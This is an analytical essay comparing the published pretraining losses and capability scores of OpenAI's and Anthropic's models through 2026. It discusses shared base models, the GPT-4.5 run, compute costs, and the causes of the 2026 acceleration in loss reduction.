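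The loss fell by less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3, then by 0.141 in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If both models split text into tokens the same way, a compressor using GPT-6.2 Astra's predictions would store OpenAI's code in about 16% less space than one using o3's.

The capability scores followed a different schedule. Of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, o1 alone supplied 15.5.

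### What o1 and o3 added

OpenAI trained o1 by RL to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives only a general description of the method, in which the models learn through training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This description resembles DeepSeek's later training of R1, though OpenAI has not published its algorithm.

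When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported results on AIME 2024, the same competition problems that DeepSeek used for R1. GPT-4o solved 12% of them, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking o1's most common answer among 64 attempts raised its score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%.

The jump from 12% to 74% does not isolate the effect of training, because o1 also used much more computation per attempt than GPT-4o. Further gains required many more attempts. The first 64-fold increase added 9 points, and a further 16-fold increase, together with the scoring model, added another 10.

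OpenAI also published charts in which o1's accuracy rose steadily with computation, both during RL and while answering. The computation axis was logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much computation as the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that sampling many answers from an ordinary model can also produce a rising line on this kind of chart. Its author guesses that o1 does better than this, but finds little evidence for it in the data OpenAI shared.

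In April 2025, OpenAI said that for o3 it had increased both the computation for RL and the amount of reasoning per answer about tenfold. Accuracy rose from 74% to 92% on AIME 2024 and from 49% to 69% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. Because OpenAI scaled up training and reasoning together, these figures can't show how much each contributed.

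The causes of faster progress are also hard to separate across the industry as a whole. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, but heavier RL, more computation per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. One test, WeirdML V2, helps a little. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI saw no acceleration on it. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at tasks like this. If that is right, the faster progress depended partly on what developers chose to train for, and a general improvement in the base model would not fully explain it.

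GPT-5 continued the pattern in August 2025. TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025) summarises an interview with Schwarzer, who led much of the research for the model. He said that an early version fell short of OpenAI's internal standard for a meaningful advance, so the team spent several months rebuilding its post-training from scratch. He estimated that the gain matched what ten times more pretraining compute would have delivered. This is an insider's rough estimate with no published calculation behind it, but it shows that OpenAI was looking to post-training for progress at the time.

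### How outsiders infer a shared base

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis on 6 January, made the best-known claim about these models. It reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base, and that post-training alone had driven 18 months of gains. Kourabi and Patel did not say how they knew this. The losses that Pachocki published ten months later fit the claim well for o1 and o3.

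Matching losses still don't prove that two models have the same weights. Suppose a test contains only two tokens. One model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives each of them 0.4. Both have a loss of 0.916, although their predictions are different. It is safer to infer from different losses that the weights differ. The same weights should give the same loss on the same data, apart from small numerical differences, so a clear gap means the developer did more next-token training or trained a new model from scratch.

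GPT-4 and GPT-4o are an example of different base models with similar losses. They split text into tokens with different tokenizers, and a new tokenizer normally means a new pretraining run. GPT-4o's input price at launch was also a sixth of GPT-4's original input price. OpenAI had apparently trained a base model that was much cheaper to run and predicted OpenAI's own code about as well as GPT-4's base model did.

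GPT-4o may even have predicted the code noticeably better, because the change of tokenizer distorts a comparison of loss per token. If GPT-4o's tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token. Unless Pachocki corrected for this, there could be a gain of about 0.05 between the two models that the chart doesn't show.

Tokenizers are less useful for comparing later releases. Developers often keep one for several generations, so two models with the same tokenizer may have different bases.

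Knowledge cutoffs are more informative, but mid-training can change them. OpenAI's documentation lists October 2023 for GPT-4o and o1, June 2024 for o3, and September 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A company could produce these cutoffs by periodically training one base model on newer text. The 0.002 difference between o1 and o3 is consistent with that explanation, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

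In a finer test, outside researchers ask each model when various well-known people died and plot its accuracy by month of death. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all do worse on deaths in late 2023 than on those shortly before and after, probably because the original training data thinned out around GPT-4o's cutoff and OpenAI later added newer text. Independent pretraining runs would be unlikely to leave the same gap.

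The test can mislead because a model may have learned a date but not give it when asked, or may answer as if the year in question had not happened yet. Further training on text about late 2023 could also fill the gap without a new base model. A gap that two models share is therefore stronger evidence of a common base than a filled gap is of a new one.

### GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.5

Observers disagree about which release first moved off the GPT-4o base. Almost four weeks after GPT-5.2 came out, SemiAnalysis still counted the whole GPT-5 series as built on that base. Others thought GPT-5.2 had a new base, and some believed GPT-5.5 was the first to have one. OpenAI's published knowledge cutoffs and prices help narrow down when the base changed.

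| Release | Date | Knowledge cutoff | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Most likely base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | Sep 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | GPT-4o's, after mid-training |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | Aug 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | New, or GPT-4o's after heavy mid-training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | Aug 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | GPT-5.2's, after more next-token training |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | Aug 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | Probably the same line as GPT-5.3 |
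| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | Dec 2025 | $5 / $30 | New |

GPT-5.2 is the hardest release to classify as having a new or old base. Its cutoff is 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, so OpenAI must at least have trained the base on newer text. The price rose by 40%, and the late-2023 gap in the recall test disappeared. Both changes suggest a new base. But the loss on OpenAI's code stayed close to GPT-4's, so a new base would have been no better than the old one at predicting that code.

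Official documents don't establish whether GPT-5.2 has a new base model. Its system card describes the training data only in general terms. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, wrote that the GPT-5.2 series had a new architecture. A new architecture usually means a new pretraining run, but DeepSeek added a new attention mechanism to V3.1-Terminus without one. The evidence leans towards a new base model about as strong as the previous one, though heavy mid-training remains possible.

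The loss began to fall clearly with GPT-5.3. RL does not affect this measure, so OpenAI must have changed the base model. But the cutoff and the price stayed the same, and only about two months had passed since GPT-5.2, so better mid-training is a more natural explanation than another complete pretraining run. The test consists of code, and extra training on code would lower the loss directly. The recall tests also support this explanation, since GPT-5.2 did badly on events from mid-2024 to mid-2025, as if its mid-training had gone wrong, and GPT-5.4 did better on early 2025.

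The evidence for a new base model is strongest for GPT-5.5. Its price was double GPT-5.4's, its knowledge cutoff moved forward again, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model, codenamed Spud, as a new pretraining run. Its loss was roughly the same as that of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's much more expensive model from early 2025.

OpenAI almost certainly moved to another new base model after that. The loss fell by roughly 0.115 in under seven months from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about four times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The new base probably arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI attributed that model partly to "big bets" in pretraining, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) records that it cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The internal model, at 0.732, shows that OpenAI had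 improved its pretraining further by the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out. That model could come from a new run or a later stage of the same one.

### The acceleration that METR measured

In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 4 to 10 times.

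At the earlier rate, the improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years, and the internal model's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken about 16 months.

The size of the acceleration depends a good deal on the earlier trend line, which averages two very different periods. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by about 0.08 within roughly a year. For the next two and a half years it hardly moved, apart from GPT-4.5. The pace in 2026 is extraordinary compared with 2023–2025 but less so compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although gains should get harder as the loss approaches its unknown minimum. The near-zero progress before 2026 may be what most needs explaining. The new rate is also uncertain because only a handful of models came after the break.

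### A backlog of research

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple explanation for both the stall and the recovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers went on finding improvements. Once it fixed the problems, it could apply all of those improvements in one run, then use computing power that had built up in the meantime for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

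There is good evidence for the first part. Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and its timing matches the break in METR's graph. In January, months before outsiders could see the losses, Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, and they predicted faster progress as a result. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates of the length of the largest runs are three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another.

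The backlog explains less of what came later. GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, and most of the fall in loss came after it. If the whole backlog had gone into GPT-5.5, the loss should have dropped sharply in April and more slowly afterwards. The later fall could be due to gw's spare computing power, but then compute explains it as much as stored-up research does. If the backlog was the main cause, the loss should fall more slowly again in 2027.

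### More compute and AI-assisted research

OpenAI has not said how much computation it used to train each of the 13 base models. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show how far the company was training bigger models for longer. The only public hint is the price, which doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's input price was then double GPT-5.5's. Larger models cost more to serve and usually more to train, so these increases fit a growing pretraining budget, but they are weak evidence because companies also charge what customers will pay.

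Alternatively, AI systems may now do enough of the research to speed up pretraining itself. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capability at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Cotra roughly calculates that AI would have to multiply researchers' effective labour about tenfold to produce this speedup. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

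Outsiders can't check the central step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate gives AI too much credit. He uses a model in which

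software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45,

where R&D compute is the computing power available for experiments. If AI multiplied researchers' output by ten and the computing power stayed fixed, software would improve about 3.5 times as fast. Doubling the computing power as well would raise that to about 4.8 times. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to below half.

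Neither estimate applies directly to OpenAI. Most of the research behind GPT-5.5 must date from 2024 and 2025, when models could do much less of the work, so AI assistance is a more plausible cause of the later and larger fall, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, than of the earlier one.

### A measurement artefact

According to Zvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

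The small test set is less of a problem for comparing models because all the models were tested on the same text. An unusually hard passage raises all their losses together, so its effect on the differences largely cancels out. Random error could easily explain the 0.002 difference between o1 and o3, but is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.14. The known change of tokenizer does not explain the larger fall either, because it happened in 2024.

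The choice of text is a more serious concern, because a model pretrained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving as much elsewhere. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous sources of progress in pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its chart would overstate the general improvement.

Anthropic's losses offer a partial check, since the company measured them on its own test data. They also began to fall faster in 2026, though by a much smaller factor. OpenAI's acceleration is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact, but the sevenfold figure may well overstate it. The most plausible explanation is that fixing pretraining and releasing a backlog started the faster decline, and larger runs, perhaps with growing help from AI, kept it going.

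### Why capability scores did not accelerate as much

Progress in loss sped up, but according to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration of the same size in the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2024, capability had accelerated while OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

On 5 December, METR researchers proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measurements, in a note that had less review than the group's usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the proposed explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model can have a much better base and still gain less than its predecessor from a long chain of reasoning.

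A related reason is that some of GPT-6 Astra's improvement seems to have gone into doing the work with less reasoning, which an index that counts only scores does not measure. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used fewer tokens. On the firm's index for coding agents, it scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with a third of the tokens. OpenAI reported a similar pattern on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes each and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each.

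## GPT-4.5: why a bigger pretraining run did not replace the older base

While OpenAI built one product after another on GPT-4o's base, it also completed a much larger pretraining run and released the result, GPT-4.5, on 27 February 2025. The new base predicted OpenAI's code better than the old one, but OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service less than five months after its release. GPT-5, which came out that August, almost certainly used the GPT-4o base again.

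### The training run

OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about two years before the training run started, according to the software company ZenML's summary of a recorded discussion among the researchers responsible. They wanted a model "10x smarter" than GPT-4 and planned to use roughly ten times the computation. By OpenAI's convention, a new whole number meant a hundredfold increase in computation, so a tenfold increase raised the version number by half, from 4 to 4.5.

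No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI trained the model across several. At one stage the team's status tracker showed an estimated finish about two years away. The researchers kept fixing and improving the software during the run, and performance jumped once they solved a few of the main problems. One bug crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps. According to a summary of the discussion by TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, the engineers traced several seemingly unrelated symptoms to a single cause. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the run was close to the limit of what the old training system could sustain.

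Up to GPT-4, computing power had been the main limit on OpenAI's models, but for parts of GPT-4.5's training, suitable data ran short first. Some of the training data came from smaller models, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-4.5's pretraining used. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates GPT-4's pretraining at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reports of GPT-4's size and training data give about 2.2 × 10²⁵, and reports of the number of chips and the length of the run give about 2.0 × 10²⁵. Ten times tmychow's estimate would put GPT-4.5 at around 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

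### Launch and withdrawal

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model a research preview and the company's largest and best model for chat. It described two complementary ways to improve models: more pretraining, as in GPT-4.5, and training to reason before answering, as in o1. The announcement included these results, with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, set to high effort.

| Test | Subject | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
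|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in open-source software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance software jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on all of these tests, and human testers preferred its answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. But it scored lower than o3-mini on science, mathematics and one of the two software tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) noted that OpenAI's white paper did not class GPT-4.5 as a "frontier model", although OpenAI had trained it with more computing power and data than any earlier release.

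GPT-4.5's price was the other difficulty. Fidelity's *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* lists a price of $75 per million input tokens, 30 times GPT-4o's $2.50. Output cost $150 per million tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Quartz reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said the company could not launch it to all paying subscribers at once because it was out of GPUs.

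Reviewers struggled to say what the extra spending had improved. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. Part of the disappointment came from what people compared GPT-4.5 with. As tmychow observes, GPT-4 had followed GPT-3.5 directly, whereas improved models had come out in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have been disappointed as well. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

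OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might not offer the model to developers for long. It gave notice on 14 April and shut off developer access on 14 July, recommending GPT-4.1 instead, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. GPT-4.1 has the same gap in its knowledge of late 2023 as GPT-5, so it probably shares GPT-4o's base. If so, OpenAI was directing developers from its newest base to an older one. GPT-4.5 remained available in ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported, but developers who had built software on it had to switch to another model.

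### A lower loss and a lower capability score

GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's code, and o3 had 0.902. GPT-4.5 therefore gave the correct token a probability of 41.6% on average (a geometric mean), and o3's base gave it 40.6%. But o3 scored higher on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

Both can be true because written reasoning raises a model's score on the index without lowering the base model's loss. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answered without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which had the better base, scored 10 points higher. The o3 model reasoned at length on a base with almost the same loss as GPT-4o's and scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o.

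A made-up example shows how reasoning can improve results more than a better base does. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 36% of such problems. A better base that raises this accuracy to 96% will solve 44%. If the first model instead learns to check its work and corrects half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 97.5%, and it will solve 60%.

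Checking helps much less when the model lacks a fact. On SimpleQA, the reasoning model o1 scored 47%, below GPT-4.5's 62.5%. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. The 12-point gap on AECI therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks. An index with more factual questions would favour GPT-4.5, though customers were increasingly paying for mathematics and code.

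### Epoch AI's account of GPT-5

Each earlier GPT generation had used more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern because OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training far more productive, so tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the large amount used for pretraining.

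Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. With older methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on a base model that cost only $20 million to pretrain. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine.

None of these sums comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls the tenfold cut in pretraining a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The $200 million figure is even less certain. In a footnote, Epoch AI puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at about $500 million and expects GPT-4.5's to have been only slightly lower. Fast Company Middle East suggested that training a model of GPT-4.5's size could cost nearly $1 billion. The post-training figure is probably too low for GPT-5, since OpenAI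 had already increased RL about tenfold between o1 and o3. But even with $20 million of post-training, the cheaper model would still cost a fifth as much as the other.

The comparison covers only the final training of each model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because outside projections had OpenAI's spending on research compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But if GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o's base, the comparison understates how much computation OpenAI saved, because Epoch AI counts the base's pretraining toward GPT-5's total even though OpenAI had done most of it by May 2024.

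### The cost and risk of another long run

GPT-4.5 supports the view that a large run is risky as well as expensive. OpenAI spent years preparing, had to train across several clusters, and soon withdrew the resulting product. In a second example, Transformer reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller competitors, possibly because xAI had put less work into its algorithms.

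A large run also takes chips away from everything else. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size he would have expected for GPT-5 on the old trend, needed at least 200,000 of them for months. According to one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers, which would have left 280,000 GPUs for research and training. This one run would have taken at least 71% of those.

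This was a strong reason to wait in 2025, but it weakens as a company buys more chips and learns to manage large training runs. OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026 that the company must have replaced its base model more than once within a year.

### Post-training on a larger model

In RL, a model generates the attempts it is trained on, so a model that takes more compute to run also takes more compute to train. DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours of RL. With a model that needs ten times as much compute to run, the same number of attempts would have taken about a million. Experiments would also take more compute, and the developer has to try many settings before the main run. Epoch AI thinks that giving GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

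A stronger base might need fewer attempts, though. tmychow points to open-source work in which RL worked much better on models with more pretraining. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that developers originally enlarged models because the small ones weren't clever enough to learn from human feedback. So a larger model uses more compute per attempt, but it may not need more in total to reach a given level of skill.

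Missing data is a more temporary obstacle. RL needs tasks with reliable scoring, and if nobody had written enough good ones by early 2025, OpenAI could not have bought them. Once they exist, a developer can use them on any base. Much of the tuning work can also be reused. A new base has different weights, so the developer must run the training again, but it can keep the tasks, the scoring programs and many of the example answers. With DeepSeek's form of distillation, specialist models built on an old base can also be used to train a new one. Redoing the tuning can therefore delay a new base by weeks or months, but it is a poor reason to keep an old one for a year and a half.

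### Serving costs and competitors

OpenAI said it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 because the model was expensive to serve. Epoch AI is less sure that this expense determined the design of GPT-5, because OpenAI could have distilled the large model into a smaller one. Distillation would have lowered the cost, but it would have added a stage of work and probably lost some quality.

Long reasoning is expensive as well. At $150 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer from GPT-4.5 cost 7.5 cents. For the same money, a reasoning model priced at GPT-4o's $10 per million could write 7,500 tokens. DeepSeek's R1-0528 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on competition problems. A larger base could be cheaper on such problems if it could solve them with much less reasoning. tmychow expected this to bring developers back to pretraining eventually.

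The cost of serving a strong base also fell quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's. It was priced at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's input price and a fifth of its output price. Prices include a profit margin, so they only roughly indicate cost, but the difference is large enough to suggest that OpenAI gained a lot by waiting for better hardware and more efficient designs.

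Competition made it harder for OpenAI to accept a long wait for a larger model. Anthropic's models had been ahead at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A reasoning model on a smaller base could be ready by the summer of 2025, while a much larger pretrained model might have taken another year. Competition explains well why OpenAI chose the smaller base for GPT-5, but it can also push a developer to pretrain a new base once rivals have one.

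### Whether GPT-4.5 was on trend

GPT-4.5's poor reception helped spread the idea that pretraining had stopped working. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said the approach had begun to offer diminishing returns. OpenAI disagreed. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

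tmychow tested this with Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text models released within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Because the models were so close in time, most of the difference between them should come from the amount of pretraining rather than from better methods. Extending the relation between compute and benchmark scores to ten times GPT-4's compute gave a prediction for GPT-4.5, and the real model matched or beat it. A comment under the essay raises a fair objection: post-training had improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so the scores of finished products can't isolate what pretraining did.

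OpenAI's losses avoid that problem, but a change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may make them hard to compare. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If both steps used about ten times more compute, as the numbering convention implies, the second brought less than half the gain. But if the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens for the same text and the chart doesn't correct for this, GPT-4.5's loss per old token would be 0.832. The fall from GPT-4 would then be 0.078, almost the same as the step before. Any such correction is unpublished, so the losses alone don't establish whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the earlier trend.

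The other half of the counter-view is that GPT-4.5 lacked only reasoning training. At launch, OpenAI predicted that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. GPT-5.5 is the closest test of this. It combined reasoning training with a base that had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and it became OpenAI's flagship. But it also benefited from another year of work on RL, so it doesn't show what OpenAI could have made from GPT-4.5 in 2025. Still, it is hard to see GPT-4.5 as a failure of pretraining, because OpenAI had a good base that it could not yet afford to tune or serve.

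### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the saving would be temporary, because post-training had started at about 1% of the cost of training and was growing, by one estimate, tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would no longer be cheap. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of data or RL tasks prevented it.

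Investing in pretraining was the right general direction. OpenAI returned to it in 2026 and credited GPT-6 Astra to large bets on both pretraining and RL. By GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss had fallen to 0.761, far below GPT-4.5's.

The claim about compute remains unconfirmed, because OpenAI has published no FLOP figure for GPT-6. A lower loss doesn't confirm it, since better algorithms and data also reduce loss. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. That is less than half of the rough estimate for GPT-4.5, so a developer could evidently build a leading model in 2026 with a smaller run. GPT-6 Astra's price is higher than GPT-5.5's but far below GPT-4.5's, which is consistent with the claim being either true or false. Epoch AI's forecast is still more likely right than wrong, because it covered RL as well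 as pretraining, and OpenAI has greatly expanded both.

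## Anthropic's Claude: three Sonnet models at one loss level, then new base models in 2026

Anthropic's Claude models also improved for a time with no fall in pretraining loss. Between June 2024 and February 2025 the company released three versions of Claude Sonnet, its mid-priced model. All three had the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. In 2026 Anthropic changed its base models several times, and loss fell as capability rose.

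### Claude's loss and AECI scores

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December 2026, twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | Mar 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
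| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Aug 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | Aug 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | Sep 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | Nov 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

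Anthropic measured these losses on its own data and in its own units, so its curve can be compared with OpenAI's only in shape, as Faisal notes.

AECI scores for both companies' models are on the same scale, but Anthropic ran its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at their public settings. This difference may explain part of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What Anthropic said about the three Sonnets

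Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a new base model, with a loss 0.016 lower than that of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had launched Opus a few months earlier at five times the price of 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also denied a rumour that Anthropic had used a larger model to train it.

The second version came out in October 2024. Anthropic presented it as an upgrade and kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so users began calling it 3.6. The company emphasised coding and a new ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to open-source software, rose from 33% to 49%. The price and the April 2024 knowledge cutoff stayed the same. All of this is consistent with new post-training on an existing base model.

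Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as a hybrid reasoning model. It could answer immediately or reason at length first, using the same weights, and developers could limit the reasoning. Anthropic said it had focused training less on competition problems and more on the kind of work businesses do. The price again stayed the same, but the knowledge cutoff moved to late 2024. Anthropic must therefore have trained the model on newer text, either by mid-training the old base or by pretraining a new one.

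At launch, Anthropic did not say whether the three models shared a base, and equal losses don't prove that they did. Mid-training is still the simpler explanation for 3.7 Sonnet. A completely new run would probably have used better methods and more data, and reaching the same loss to three decimal places would have been a coincidence.

Capability, as measured by AECI, rose by 2.9 points in the four months from 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet and by 7.6 in the next four months, when Anthropic added long reasoning with 3.7 Sonnet. The second gain resembles OpenAI's jump from GPT-4o to o1, and its source is ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic tested each model at its best settings, so 3.7 Sonnet's score reflects both the training that taught it to reason for longer and the longer reasoning itself.

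### New base models in 2026

The loss fell by only about 0.012 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, judging by 机器之心's comparison. It then fell faster, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos was a new class of model larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest, so some of the improvement probably came from size. Anthropic credited the accompanying jump in capability to human research. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them, but it kept the details confidential. Some outside observers suspect that more training compute also contributed.

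Fable 5 followed in June with the same loss as Mythos Preview, so it probably had the same base with two more months of post-training. Fable 5.1, released in August, had a loss only 0.002 lower, which a little mid-training could explain.

The changes were clearer in the autumn. In September, Opus 5.5 had a lower loss (0.243) than Fable 5.1, even though Opus is the smaller class. Anthropic must have improved its data or methods between the two models, or trained the smaller one for longer. Fable 5.2 then reached 0.237 in November.

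Anthropic's public documents contained little evidence of this last change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for that release, the long safety report that accompanies a new model, and found no meaningful difference in its summary of how Anthropic trained the model. But the loss had fallen by 0.011 since Fable 5.1, so Anthropic must have changed the base model.

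The price also fell, from $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5 to $8 for Fable 5.2, which is weak evidence that Anthropic did not simply make the model bigger.

Anthropic's unreleased models were already ahead of the released ones. The internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out three months later. The one from November had a loss of 0.225 and was the most capable model in internal use at Anthropic. The next frontier model may take longer, because Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining it by at least six weeks.

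### How the curve compares with OpenAI's

From June 2024 to April 2026, Claude's loss fell at an average of 0.016 a year. From April to November 2026, it fell at 0.022 a year counting only released models, or 0.043 counting the November internal model as well. The pace rose by a factor of 1.4 or 2.7, respectively. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham found a factor of about seven for OpenAI, even without counting its internal model.

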